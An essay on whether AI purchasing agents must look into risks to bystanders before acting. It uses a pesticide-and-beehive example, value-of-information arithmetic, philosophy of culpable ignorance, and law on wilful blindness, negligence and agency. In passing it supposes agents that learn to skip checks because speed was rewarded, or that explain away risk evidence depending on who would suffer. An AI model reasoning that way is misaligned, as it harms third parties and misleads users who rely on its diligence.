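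An agent also has to think of the questions, and current models are not very good at this. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, gave models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers. The model received a short request and incomplete records, while an operator knew several more facts about the day. The operator answered only questions about particular things, so a model that asked "any other constraints?" learned nothing. Some of the hidden facts changed the best plan, and the researchers added others that sounded just as important but left it unchanged. In one task, the best plan changed because vehicle 1 had to be back by 10:00, but a 10:40 deadline for vehicle 2 made no difference.

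The four models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the look-alikes. Their first plans were unworkable in 58% to 98% of the tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts from the start. Evidently they were much better at using the facts than at knowing which ones to ask for. These facts concerned the job the user wanted done. Facts about strangers may be harder to think of, since a user who orders pesticide doesn't mention the neighbours.

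Personal assistants have a similar weakness. In *π-Bench* (2026), which tests them on long tasks, agents often answered the explicit request plausibly but left unstated requirements unresolved until the user spelled them out. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a user who turns on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment. Simply silencing the phone would also block calls from emergency contacts. To avoid this mistake, the assistant has to consider who might call, but it doesn't have to search for anything.

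An agent's capacity to inquire therefore helps most where somebody has already worked out what to ask. Hive registers and safety data sheets exist because people did that work for pesticides. Elsewhere, an agent needs a way to decide which of its many possible questions are worth asking.

### What a question is worth

In *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025) treat how much information an assistant should seek before acting as a design problem. In their example, a lawyer tells an assistant to circulate a legal brief for feedback, and the assistant doesn't realise that only the in-house team should see it. An assistant needs to find out enough to avoid such mistakes without inquiring so much that it loses the convenience that made it worth using. Gabriel and colleagues recommend check-ins before high-stakes decisions, logs of what agents do,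 and redress for people when things go wrong. These safeguards are sensible, but they don't settle which everyday instructions an assistant should look into before carrying them out.

The value of information, which put a price on checking the hive register earlier, provides a rule for that. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn it into a procedure that a language model can follow:

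1. Estimate how likely each possible state of the world is, and find the act with the best expected result.
2. For each possible answer to a question, revise the estimates and find the act that would then be best.
3. Average those best results, giving each answer a weight equal to its probability.
4. Subtract the result expected without asking. The difference is the value of the question.

Value of asking = Σ P(answer) × (best expected result given the answer) − (best expected result now)

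The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, and acts once no question is worth asking. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that the value of a question is never negative for someone who uses the answer correctly and cares only about the expected result.

Dong and colleagues compared this procedure with simpler ones, such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model's confidence reached a set threshold. The procedure matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One test mixed games of guessing an animal, worth 1 point each, with medical diagnoses worth 10. When the penalty for each question was low, the procedure scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. A single threshold does worse here because being 80% sure may be enough for an animal but not for a disease.

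This version weighs the benefit to the user's goals against the user's effort. An agent that followed it exactly would look for hives only if the user cared about the bees. The calculation has to give the neighbour's losses some weight of their own.

### The pesticide order with the neighbour included

Call that weight w. It is the amount that one unit of a stranger's welfare counts in the agent's choice against one unit of the user's. At w = 1 the neighbour counts as much as the user, and at w = 0 she doesn't count at all. Suppose spray A is worth 10 to the user and a bee-safe alternative, B, is worth 6. There is a 10% chance that A would cost the neighbour 200. (These units replace the dollar amounts used earlier.)

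Without checking, the agent compares:

A: 10 − 10% × 200 × w = 10 − 20w

B: 6

A comes out ahead if w is below 0.2, and B if it is above.

Suppose the agent can make a perfect check, one that always shows correctly whether A would do the damage. Nine times in ten the check shows no danger, and the agent buys A, which is worth 10. One time in ten it shows danger, and A is then worth 10 − 200w. The agent switches to B, worth 6, if w is above 0.02. If it would switch, its expected result with the check is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. The value of the check is 9.6 minus what the agent could expect without checking.

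| Stranger weight (w) | Choice without checking | Value of a perfect check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.02 | A | 0 |
| 0.02 to 0.2 | A | 20w − 0.4 |
| Above 0.2 | B | 3.6 |

If the burden of checking is 3, only an agent with w above 0.17 should check. If the burden is 0.01, a weight of about 0.0205 is enough, or roughly a fiftieth of the weight the agent gives its user. In that case, an agent that gives strangers a twentieth of the weight it gives its user should look for hives, and so should an agent that weighs everyone equally. So people who disagree about how much an agent should favour its user can still agree that it should make checks that take almost no effort.

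An agent with no concern for the neighbour should not look even if looking is free, because it would buy A whatever it found. The same is true at w = 0.01, where the neighbour's loss of 200 counts as 2, less than the 4 the user would give up by switching. A check could change the agent's choice once w exceeds 0.02, but only because the possible harm is fifty times the user's loss from switching. If the harm were only twice the user's loss, w would have to exceed 0.5.

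Either the neighbour or the user can gain from the check, depending on w. At w = 0.1 the agent would otherwise have bought A, so checking reduces the neighbour's expected loss from 20 to zero and leaves the user 0.4 worse off on average. At w = 1 the agent would otherwise have bought B, and the neighbour was already safe. The user gets the whole benefit of 3.6, because nine times in ten the agent can buy the better spray. An agent that takes strangers' interests seriously but cannot look anything up has to take many unnecessary precautions that leave its user worse off.

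### When a check misses some of the danger

Real registers have gaps and outdated entries. Suppose a check gives a false alarm in 10% of the cases where A would be harmless, and let w = 1. After an all-clear, the agent should buy A only if the remaining chance of harm is below 2%, because at 2% the expected harm is 4, which equals the extra benefit of A to the user.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 orders would do harm. A check that catches 80% of the harms lets through 20 harmful orders and 810 harmless ones, so the chance of harm after an all-clear is 20 in 830, or 2.4%. That is too high, so the agent should buy B whether or not the check raises an alarm, and the check is worth nothing. A check that catches 90% lets through 10 harmful orders and 810 harmless ones, which lowers the chance to 1.2%. The agent can then buy A in those 820 cases. It gains 4 each time, or 3,280 in total, and the neighbours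 lose 10 × 200 = 2,000. The net gain is 1,280, or 1.28 per order. The check must catch more than about 83.5% of harms to be worth anything.

Pongiglione's view that quality matters more than effort fits this result. Reading the 80% register ten times doesn't turn it into a 90% one. An agent that trusted the register's all-clear would do worse, by an average of 0.68 per order, than if it had never looked, because it would give up the safe choice on weak evidence.

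The value of a flawed check also depends on w in a way that may seem backwards.

| Stranger weight (w) | Perfect check | Catches 90% of harms | Catches 80% of harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.60 | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 3.60 | 2.88 | 2.52 |
| 0.5 | 3.60 | 2.28 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 3.60 | 1.28 | 0 |

*Both flawed checks give false alarms in 10% of harmless cases.*

The 80% check is useful to an agent that gives the neighbour's interests a tenth as much weight as the user's, because that agent would otherwise buy A and an alarm is enough to stop it. An agent that weighs the two equally would buy B without the check, and an all-clear isn't reliable enough to change its mind, so the check is useless to it. Greater concern for strangers can therefore be a reason to take a precaution instead of searching.

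Two poor checks can also be worth making together when neither is worth making alone. Suppose two registers each catch 80% of harms, and their omissions and false alarms are unrelated. If the agent buys A only when both give an all-clear, 4 of the 100 harmful orders get through, along with 729 harmless ones. At w = 1, the pair is worth about 2.13 per order, although each register alone is worth nothing. Dong and colleagues' procedure looks only one question ahead, so an agent using it would consult neither register. Tang and colleagues found the same pattern in a planning task. A 25-minute limit on rides made no difference to an agent that knew only the records, but it mattered once the agent knew the other hidden facts.

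Asking a person is also an imperfect check. When agents in that study proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the human operators' replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from a standard simulated operator. Developers who test their agents only against simulated people may therefore expect too much from asking a user or a neighbour a single question.

### How small a risk is worth checking

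Most purchases carry much less than a 10% chance of harming somebody. Let p be the chance that A would do the damage. As long as the agent would buy A without looking, a perfect check is worth:

p × (200w − 4)

The check finds the danger with probability p. Finding it prevents a loss that counts as 200w but costs the user 4, so at w = 1 the expected benefit, before the cost of the check, is 196p. This formula applies for p up to 2%, above which the agent would buy B anyway. If the check costs 0.01, it is worth making when p is greater than 0.01 ÷ 196, or about 1 in 19,600.

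A person who loses the equivalent of 2 units by searching for five minutes should check only if p is above 1 in 98. The agent should look into risks 200 times smaller than the person should, even though both give the neighbour the same weight. If the agent gave the neighbour a tenth of the weight it gives the user, its cutoff would be 1 in 1,600, still far below the person's.

This gives the agent a partial answer to Hartford. It can skip questions that are too unlikely to matter, and each check it makes can be expected to save more than it costs. But when the agent would otherwise have bought A, the user pays for a search that benefits the neighbour. A user who places hundreds of orders might reasonably object to the total, even if every check was worthwhile for the two of them together. Companies could spread the cost across users, as they already do with fraud checks.

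The rule will also sometimes look too lenient. Suppose the risk of killing someone's bees is 1 in 30,000, so the agent doesn't check, and the bees die. The owner can say that a search costing 0.01 would have saved them. She is right, but nothing distinguished her case from the other 29,999, and searching in all 30,000 would have cost 300 to prevent a net loss of 196. Someone who adds up gains and losses across people will accept this answer, but someone who thinks the agent owed her in particular a moment's attention may not.

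In practice, the agent also needs an estimate of p before it looks, and a deeply ignorant agent has none. The company behind it can learn from complaints and accident records how often garden sprays harm neighbours. It could also have agents research a few orders much more thoroughly than the formula justifies. If one order in 1,000 gets a search that costs 5, the average cost per order rises by only 0.005. Anything the search reveals about the product can improve the other 999 orders, so information can be worth far more to the company than it is for any single purchase.

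An agent could instead use minimax regret, a rule that needs no probabilities. Tang and colleagues take it from the statistician Leonard Savage. It selects the choice whose largest possible shortfall from the best option is smallest. At w = 1, buying A is 196 worse than buying B if there are hives, and buying B is 4 worse than buying A if there are none. The rule therefore favours B, and it values a perfect check at up to 4 however unlikely the hives are. Tang and colleagues use it to grade whether a fact was worth asking about, and it works well for that. As a general guide to searching it would be much too cautious, because the agent would give up almost 4 to rule out a one-in-a-million danger.

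Even a good estimate covers only the effects someone thought to include. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses the "problem of cluelessness": even mundane choices have many long-term, indirect effects that nobody can foresee. The order for spray A might influence what the shop stocks next year, which might affect many more bees than the neighbour's. The agent therefore may not be able to know which spray is better overall, but this is a reason to keep searching only if a search could reveal those effects.

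### Whether duty-based theories can require the search

The calculations above weigh the neighbour's loss against the user's gain. Many philosophers think morality consists at least partly of duties, such as keeping promises and not injuring people, which don't depend only on adding up results. Some of them hold that a person's duties depend on what that person believes, a view called subjective deontology. On this view, the duty to keep promises becomes a duty to do what one believes will keep them. Its appeal is that people can follow it even when they don't know the facts, because they usually know what they believe.

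Holly Smith (2014), in *The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting*, argues that such theories have a fatal flaw because they cannot properly require anyone to gather information. Her main example is Claire, a manager who has to lay off either Max or Mina. Justice is best served if she lays off the less productive employee. If she doesn't know who that is, the second-best solution is to lay off Max, the more recent hire. She could find out who is less productive before deciding, and it seems clear that she should.

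If Claire investigates, she will have a duty to lay off the person she then believes is less productive. If she doesn't, she will have a duty to lay off Max. She will fulfil her duty either way, so to explain why she should investigate, the theory would have to give her more credit for fulfilling the duty that investigation creates.

Smith denies that it can, and gives an example. Kate asks Devon to look after her cat while she is away, and Fred asks Devon to look after Fred's goldfish. Both could easily find somebody else. Breaking a promise to feed the cat would be worse than breaking a promise to feed the goldfish, but this gives Devon no reason to choose the cat. Smith concludes that people get no credit for fulfilling a duty they created themselves, although breaking one still counts against them. Both of Claire's options then score zero, so the theory gives her no duty to investigate.

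The same reasoning would excuse the agent that orders pesticide without checking the register. Suppose it has a duty not to buy anything it believes will kill the neighbour's bees. If it doesn't check, it has no such belief and can buy A without breaking the duty. If it checks and finds hives, it can comply by buying B. The theory therefore gives the agent no reason to check, and a user who wants A has a reason to prefer that it doesn't.

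Swenson (2016), in *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information*, accepts Smith's conclusion about Devon but not her conclusion about Claire. He compares an employer who pays her workers a living wage with one who cannot afford to and pays as close to it as she can. Neither does anything wrong, but the second case is regrettable in that it falls short of an ideal of justice. Claire also falls short of an ideal if she lays off Max without investigating first. Devon doesn't, because the ideal for promises is to keep every promise one has made, and he can do that with either pet. The theory can therefore give Claire more credit for investigating without implying that Devon should choose the cat.

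This distinction seems right, but it helps little in doubtful cases. Swenson advises theorists to start from cases where a person clearly ought to gather information, and to look for principles that explain why. Claire clearly should investigate, but an agent needs to know whether to check for a risk of 1 in 10,000, and intuition doesn't settle that.

In *The Problem of Ignorance*, Lee-Stronach (2020) similarly objects that Swenson's account gives no guidance when an investigation is only 99% accurate. He adds that coming closer to an ideal isn't always an improvement. If Claire could learn who was less productive only by invading Max's and Mina's privacy, doing so would bring her closer to one part of the ideal of a just layoff but might still be worse overall. An agent that read a neighbour's private posts to protect her bees could make the same mistake.

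Lee-Stronach's own solution uses the value of information. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that fulfilling a duty of one's own making earns no credit. But he rejects Smith's assumption that Claire's duty to investigate depends on what she believes outright. She has no belief about who is less productive, but she can still give each possibility a probability between 40% and 60%. If laying off the right person scores 0 and laying off the wrong person scores −1, her expected score is about −0.5 if she acts now and about −0.01 if she first investigates with 99% accuracy, so she ought to investigate. The same reasoning counts against buying spray A unchecked, since that has a 10% chance of doing what the duty forbids.

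Smith anticipated this kind of reply and doubted it would work. If laying off the less productive person has some value, she asked, what is the value of laying off someone who has only a 40% chance of being that person? Lee-Stronach replies that decision theorists have versions of their theory for people who are averse to risk, and for values that cannot be traded against each other. Critics would have to show that none of these versions suits a theory of duties.

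That is a fair reply to Smith, but the choice of version greatly affects how much an agent must look up. Suppose the duty not to kill a neighbour's bees takes priority over any saving to the user. Then even a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking the duty outweighs the advantage of spray A, and the agent must either check every time or always buy B. The cutoff of 1 in 19,600 disappears, and Hartford's problem of excessive demands returns. If the duty instead has a large but limited weight, that weight replaces 200w in the earlier formula, and some risks are again too small to be worth checking. A defender of duties could also declare that risks below some level don't count. Either way, a duty-based theory needs a number to determine when the agent can stop looking, and many people find such theories attractive partly because they seem not to need one.

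Lee-Stronach's use of a range of probabilities also has a drawback. Good's proof that free information never makes a choice worse assumes exact probabilities, and Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele showed in 2016 that the result doesn't carry over to people whose probabilities are ranges. This doesn't affect Claire, whose score without investigating is between −0.4 and −0.6, far below −0.01, but it could matter in closer cases.

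Claire also knows that one of the two employees is less productive, and that she could find out which. A deeply ignorant agent lacks this kind of knowledge, so on Lee-Stronach's calculation it has no reason to look, and Smith's objection still holds for that agent.

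## Whether an AI agent can be at fault for not knowing

Suppose the agent buys the cheap pesticide without checking the hive register, the user sprays it, and the neighbour's bees die. The neighbour may want to know whether the agent had a duty to check, whether it is to blame for not checking, and who should pay for the bees. These questions can have different answers. A trainee pharmacist who hands a customer two drugs that interact badly had a duty to check for interactions. If the pharmacy never taught him to check, he may be blameless, but the pharmacy still owes the customer compensation.

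For the pesticide order, a three-second check is valuable enough that the agent has a duty to make it, at least when it has some evidence of a risk. Even if people can sensibly blame an AI agent, which many deny, blame requires more than a failure to meet this duty, and philosophers disagree about what else it requires.

### Tracing blame to a knowing choice

Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy hold the strictest view, volitionism. They think a person is to blame for something done in ignorance only if the ignorance results from an earlier occasion when that person knowingly did wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out their argument using the example of John, who starts a treadmill under Mary because he thinks the button is a light switch.

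1. John didn't know what the button did, so he is to blame for Mary's fall only if he is to blame for not knowing.
2. People cannot choose their beliefs at will. John can therefore be to blame for not knowing only through something he did or failed to do earlier, such as throwing away the staff booklet unread. This is a benighting act.
3. Throwing away a booklet is an act like any other, so he is to blame for it only if he knew at the time that it was wrong and might leave him ignorant of something important.
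4. If he didn't know that either, his blame depends on some still earlier act, and the same reasoning applies to that one.
5. The chain can end in blame only at an act that John performed while consciously believing that, all things considered, he ought not to.

Such acts seem to be uncommon. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, Zimmerman and Levy conclude that people are to blame much less often than we suppose. Rosen puts more weight on how hard such acts are to detect. Before throwing the booklet away, someone who thinks he should read it often persuades himself that it can't matter much. He then no longer believes he is doing wrong, and an observer could not tell him from someone who does. Rosen infers that we are never in a good position to blame anybody.

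The regress ends very quickly for an AI agent. John might have skipped a safety briefing at some point in the preceding years, but an agent may begin each task with no memory of the last one, and it did not choose its training. If it never thought of bees during the order, a volitionist can find almost no earlier choices to blame except other people's.

If the agent did think of bees, the evidence could be better than any Rosen expects to have about a human. Many agents write out their reasoning, and a log might contain a line such as "there may be hives nearby and I ought to check, but the user wants this done quickly". Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that such written reasoning may not accurately reflect how the agent operates, so even that line would not settle whether the agent knowingly chose not to check.

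Most philosophers think an argument that excuses nearly everyone must contain a mistake. A common response still requires awareness but accepts a weaker form of it. Rik Peels and others accept a belief at the back of the mind, like that of a babysitter who knows about a child's allergy but forgets it at lunchtime. For Guerrero, awareness of a real risk is enough, so an agent that estimated a 5% chance of beehives nearby and ordered the spray anyway would be blameworthy, even if it never concluded that ordering was wrong. The babysitter's kind of belief is harder to identify in a language model. If asked a minute later whether the spray could hurt anything nearby, the agent would probably mention bees at once, so it had the general knowledge, but it may never have formed a view about this order.

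### Ignorance that shows too little concern

Bob, the factory owner whose waste flows towards a town, is at fault if he never investigates it. Hartford also describes a second Bob, who does investigate. His investigators almost all agree that the waste is toxic and that the amounts he releases will do terrible harm. They also report a few inconsistent results and find that very small amounts might be safe. Bob dwells on the inconsistencies, decides that probably nobody will get hurt, and carries on as before. He believes this because believing otherwise would cost him money.

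The second Bob has met any simple duty to look. He may also sincerely believe his own conclusion, and if so, volitionists will struggle to find a moment when he knowingly did wrong. Yet he hardly seems better than the first Bob. Quality-of-will theorists such as Nomy Arpaly, Elizabeth Harman and Matthew Talbert can explain why. They hold that people deserve blame for acts that express too little concern for others, and both Bobs care too little about the town.

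So ignorance excuses an act only when it means the act doesn't reflect a lack of concern. Hartford (2019), in *Moral and Factual Ignorance*, gives the example of Ned, who leaves no tip in a country where waiters live on tips, because in the only country he knows a tip would be an insult. He looks rude, but he was trying to be polite. A developer can check whether an agent resembles Ned by telling it about the hives and seeing whether it changes the order. If it still buys the cheap product, it doesn't have Ned's excuse.

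The second Bob suggests another test. Suppose the register lists two hives, the entry is eighteen months old, and the agent decides that the beekeeper has probably given them up. That could be a fair guess, but suppose the same agent also finds an eighteen-month-old note that the user's dog reacts badly to one ingredient, and treats it as decisive. The agent may be entitled to give the dog more weight than the bees when deciding what to do about a given risk, but its estimate of how likely an old record is to be out of date should be the same for both. If the estimates differ only because of who would suffer the loss, the agent is reasoning like Bob.

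Most quality-of-will theorists also think it matters little how someone came to be uncaring. On their view, an agent that overlooks neighbours because its developer rewarded speed would be no less to blame. Levy and William FitzPatrick object that someone deserves blame only if we could reasonably have expected better of them. This objection seems especially strong for software, whose attitudes, if it has any, are shaped largely by other people.

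### What the agent could and should have noticed

George Sher describes a mother, Alessandra, who leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. The errand normally takes a few minutes, but this time a dispute keeps her there for hours. She forgets the dog and returns to find it unconscious. She loves the dog and never knowingly took a risk. Sher still thinks she is blameworthy, because she could and should have remembered.

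Randolph Clarke and Fernando Rudy-Hiller defend similar views, which philosophers call capacitarian. Rudy-Hiller, writing as Rudy in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, objects that volitionists rely on too narrow an idea of control. On his view, people are directly to blame for ignorance they were able to avoid, provided nothing serious stood in their way. Levy and Talbert suspect that we blame Alessandra only because the outcome was so bad that we imagine she didn't care. Samuel Murray and colleagues have found evidence against this. The people they asked gave the most weight to whether the forgetful person had a fair opportunity to remember.

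Capacitarians rely on norms of awareness, which require an agent to notice things, such as the bee warning on the product page in front of it. A duty of inquiry instead requires the agent to act, for example by opening the register. An agent can fail to inquire because it has already failed to notice something, as happens in many of the cases that volitionists cannot account for.

Software is easier to test for capacities than people are, because a developer can rerun the same order a hundred times, while nobody can put Alessandra through the same afternoon again. If the agent consults the register in 97 runs out of 100, it is clearly able to think of bees. If it never does so unless somebody mentions them, it may not be. The three misses are harder to judge. Miller points out in *The Epistemic Condition* that human capacities are not completely reliable and that even conscientious people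 sometimes fail to notice things. A model's output usually involves some randomness, so the three neighbours who lose their bees may have had bad luck that no further effort by the agent would have prevented.

The theories agree on an agent that knows it should check and doesn't, and part company elsewhere.

| What happened | Volitionism | Quality of will | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing suggested a risk to bees, and the agent never thought of them | Blameless | Blameless, unless it never considers anyone but its user | Blameless |
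| The page carried a warning that the agent overlooked | Blameless, unless it knowingly skipped the text | Depends on whether a warning about the user would have caught its attention | To blame, if it normally notices such warnings |
| The agent concluded that it ought to check, and didn't | To blame | To blame | To blame |
| The agent read the entry and explained it away | Blameless, if it believed its own explanation | To blame | To blame, if it could have weighed the entry properly |

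The second row probably covers most real failures. The choice of theory also matters most in these cases, so anyone who says flatly that the agent is or isn't to blame for overlooking a warning has taken a side in an unsettled dispute.

### Whether culpable ignorance excuses what follows

A person who is to blame for not knowing something may or may not also be to blame for the harm they then do. Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) separates these two questions and describes three answers to the second. Conservatives hold that culpable ignorance does not excuse the later act, moderates that it partly excuses it, and liberals that it fully excuses it. Liberals still blame the person for the "benighting act", the earlier act or omission that left them ignorant.

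Goodrich's *In Defense of Moderation* (2023) adapts one of Smith's examples. Anne, training as a lifeguard, slips out for a ten-minute smoke although she knows she may miss something important, and she misses the lesson on resuscitating infants. Later she pulls a baby from a pool and gives it the adult treatment. The baby dies, though the right method would have saved it.

Smith defends the liberal answer by arguing that an act is blameworthy only if it arises from bad desires. Anne's smoke break did, but at the poolside she wanted only to save the baby. In 1983 Smith concluded that conservatives and moderates could defend their answers only by accepting moral luck, the idea that chance can affect how blameworthy we are. Suppose another trainee slipped out with Anne and never came across a drowning infant. The two behaved equally badly, so blaming Anne more would mean blaming her for something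 outside her control. Smith now thinks that no argument for the conservative or moderate answer is available.

Goodrich defends the moderates by holding that a person who acts wrongly is culpable unless she has an excuse. He therefore has to show only that Anne's good motive at the pool falls short of a full excuse, not that her bad motive during training produced her act there. Her earlier recklessness can count against the excuse. This account fits what most people would say about Anne, but Goodrich admits that a liberal who starts from Smith's theory of blame need not accept it.

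The dispute matters less for a company whose model places a million pesticide orders. If each order has an independent 5% chance of exposing a beekeeper's hives, the number of beekeepers exposed will almost certainly be between 49,000 and 51,000. Luck explains the difference between Anne and the other trainee, but it has little effect on the total harm from the company's decision. A liberal will blame the company once, for switching off the check, and a conservative will blame it for every dead colony, but on either view the foreseeable damage is about $10 million.

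### Training or configuring an agent not to look

Smith's benighting acts are things people do to themselves. When a company's training leaves an agent ignorant, one party has done this to another, so the term may not fit. If the agent is only a tool, the term does fit, because the company acts through the tool and has kept itself from learning about the hives. If the agent is responsible in its own right, the company is more like a manager who forbids a gardener to read safety labels, which is wrong whether or not the gardener is also at fault.

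The fault also depends on why somebody prevented the search. A developer that stops its agents from reading neighbours' social media has a good reason, even though the agents will miss some hives as a result. A shop that blocks the public register because customers abandon their baskets when they hear about bees has no such defence. A developer that rewards quick, cheap purchases and never discovers that its agent has learned to skip checks falls between these cases, because nobody intended the ignorance. A capacity theorist would ask whether the developer could and should have noticed. It probably should have, since it could have placed a few hundred test orders.

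Users can also be responsible. Someone who tells an agent to buy the spray and stop looking things up may just be in a hurry. But if she has seen the hives over the fence and gives the instruction so that nobody will mention them, she is only pretending not to know.

Responsibility is most likely to go unassigned when a company other than the developer, called the deployer, uses the agent in its shop. The developer may assume that the shop will add checks for the products it sells. The shop may assume that a careful model needs no added checks, and the user may assume that anything on sale is safe. None of them believes they are doing wrong, so a volitionist finds no one to blame. The practical remedy is to decide in advance who must check, as Goodin recommends for general duties. The deployer is often the natural choice for product risks because it knows which goods the agent will buy.

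### The case that no AI agent is ever at fault

A sceptic can accept any of these theories for human beings and deny that they apply to software. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems matter morally without being moral agents, since the purposes they serve come from the people who design and use them. Each theory of blame appears to presuppose something a program lacks. Volitionists require the agent to believe consciously that it is doing wrong, and nobody has shown that a language model is conscious. Quality-of-will theorists require concern, but a model can produce the sentence "the neighbour's bees matter" without anything mattering to it. Capacities alone cannot be enough, because a smoke alarm that could have detected a fire and didn't is faulty, yet it would make no sense to resent it.

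Blame also hurts people, prompts guilt and apology, and may lead to punishment. It can't affect a program in these ways. Robert Sparrow, writing about autonomous weapons in 2007, argued that nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer. It is also unclear what the neighbour would be blaming. The run that placed the order has ended, thousands of copies of the same model are running other tasks, and the developer may have replaced them all by the time she complains.

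There is also a practical worry that blaming the agent gives the people behind it a way to avoid responsibility. After Air Canada's website chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discount fare, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and made the airline pay.

Someone who thinks AI agents can be at fault might reply that we blame companies, which have no feelings either. The sceptic can answer that a company consists of people who can feel ashamed of what it did, and that it has money to pay for the damage. A better reply to the sceptic is that agents respond to reasons, which smoke alarms don't do. If a good agent is told about the hives, it will cancel the order, explain the danger to the user, and apply the lesson to a pond that nobody mentioned. But a being might respond to a wide range of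 reasons and still feel no guilt. The sceptic therefore has a strong case against punishing or resenting today's agents, but a weaker case for the claim that no AI system could ever be at fault.

The duty to inquire does not have to wait for the outcome. Clarke's version of the capacity theory shows how to state it without blame. He denies that norms of awareness create moral obligations, and treats them as standards for judging whether a lapse was faulty. Rudy-Hiller doubts that people's ignorance can be faulty without being culpable, but for a product the distinction is entirely ordinary. A shopping agent could be held to a standard like this:

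- Before an order, it considers who besides the user the order could harm.
- It makes any check worth more than its cost, unless the check would intrude on someone's privacy.
- It judges evidence of a risk in the same way whoever would suffer the loss.
- It records what it checked, what it found and why it stopped.

Engineers can test all four, and an agent that fails them is defective whether or not it is at fault. The people who build, sell and configure the agent bear the obligation.

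A design standard concerns an agent's average performance, so it doesn't fully address the neighbour's complaint about her own bees. Even a well-built agent will miss some hives, and then no one is at fault. The neighbour can still be compensated if the law doesn't require fault, as Page proposed for toxic chemicals.

### Wilful blindness and negligence

Many crimes require that the defendant acted knowingly, which would seem to acquit people who could have found out the facts but chose not to. Judges closed this gap with the doctrine of wilful blindness.

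A stranger in a Tijuana bar offered Jewell $100 to drive a car into the United States. The car had 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. Jewell knew about the compartment but testified that he did not know what was in it. Writing for the majority in *United States v. Jewell*, Judge Browning (1976) upheld the conviction, reasoning that "deliberate ignorance and positive knowledge are equally culpable". He held that acting knowingly includes being aware that something is highly probable and taking care not to confirm it.

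Four judges dissented. Anthony Kennedy, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote for them that the trial judge had not told the jury to find any such awareness. He gave the example of a child whose mother gives him a wrapped present in Mexico. The child may decide not to look inside until he gets home, and he is still innocent. Kennedy feared that juries would convict people simply because a reasonable person would have inspected the car.

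The case closest to the hive register is *United States v. Giovanetti* (1990). Nicholas Janis rented a house near Chicago to associates of a gambling ring, who used it to take bets by telephone. The house was a short way down a side street off his route to work, and prosecutors argued that he could easily have driven past to see what was happening. Judge Posner replied that failing to do so showed a lack of curiosity, which is different from avoiding the truth. Janis would have been avoiding the truth if the house had been on his usual route and he had changed the route so as not to see it. Posner added that avoidance can also be purely mental, as when someone deliberately suppresses their normal curiosity. There was no evidence that Janis had done either, and he got a new trial.

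So for crimes that require knowledge, it is not enough that checking was easy. The US Supreme Court set a similar standard in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. A Hong Kong company, Pentalpha, bought a French firm's deep fryer in a market where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything but its appearance. It then hired a lawyer to search for patents the copy might infringe, without telling him it was a copy, and he found none. The Court held that wilful blindness requires a belief that a fact is highly probable and deliberate action to avoid learning it, and that a jury could find both here. Recklessness and negligence do not qualify. The Ninth Circuit, which decided *Jewell*, now has a model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, that rules out a finding of knowledge where the defendant was merely "negligent, careless, or foolish".

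By these standards, an agent that never opens the register is like Janis driving his usual route to work. A shop that disables the lookup because it expects bad news is like a driver who changes his route to avoid seeing something, and a user who hides from her agent what she saw over the fence treats it as Pentalpha treated its lawyer. Even in these last two cases, the first requirement may not be met, because a 5% chance of hives is not a high probability. The shop can think each order unlikely to endanger bees and still be practically certain that some of its million orders do. None of the three opinions settles whether that certainty would meet the requirement.

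Negligence suits the neighbour's claim much better. She has to prove only that someone who owed her reasonable care failed to take it and that this failure killed her bees, not that anyone knew about her hives. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm. For the pesticide order, this test gives the same answer as the value of information, which is that skipping the lookup is careless unless the lookup costs more than $9.25. Courts don't apply Hand's formula mechanically, but they do consider how easy a precaution was. The low cost of information therefore matters far more for negligence than for wilful blindness.

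### Agency law and the people outside the bargain

The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, generally treats a principal as knowing what their agent knows or has reason to know, when the fact is material to the agent's duties (American Law Institute, *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, 2006). Lawyers call this imputed knowledge. If a buyer's agent learns that a house has a disputed boundary and doesn't tell the buyer, the buyer may be unable to plead ignorance. There are exceptions, such as when the agent was working against the principal.

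Applying the rule to software could discourage checking, because a user might be treated as knowing about the hives if her agent read the register, even if it never mentioned them to her, but might not be if it never looked. The label's warning gives the agent reason to know that the product kills bees, but that falls short of reason to know that there are hives next door. Negligence law encourages checking, since not looking can itself be careless. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, so a court would have to extend the rule to software by analogy. It would be fairer to do so only when the agent had told the user what it found, or when she had arranged not to be told.

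Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, use agency law to show that developers, who mostly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, have given little thought to loyalty or to the third parties an agent deals with. They want agents to disclose whom they act for, so that a seller can decide whether to do business and knows whom to hold to the bargain. They also explain that an agent has implied authority to do what it reasonably understands the task to need, because a principal cannot spell out everything. An agent told to send a document overnight, for example, may choose the courier. An agent told to order pesticide would likewise seem to have authority to take a quick look at a hive register.

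The third parties Riedl and Desai discuss are mainly people on the other side of a transaction. The neighbour isn't buying or selling anything, and disclosing the user's name to the shop would not help her because she never sees the disclosure. Riedl and Desai also caution against treating software as the equal of a human agent. A person who spends $150 after being told to spend $100 may owe the difference, but a program can't pay it.

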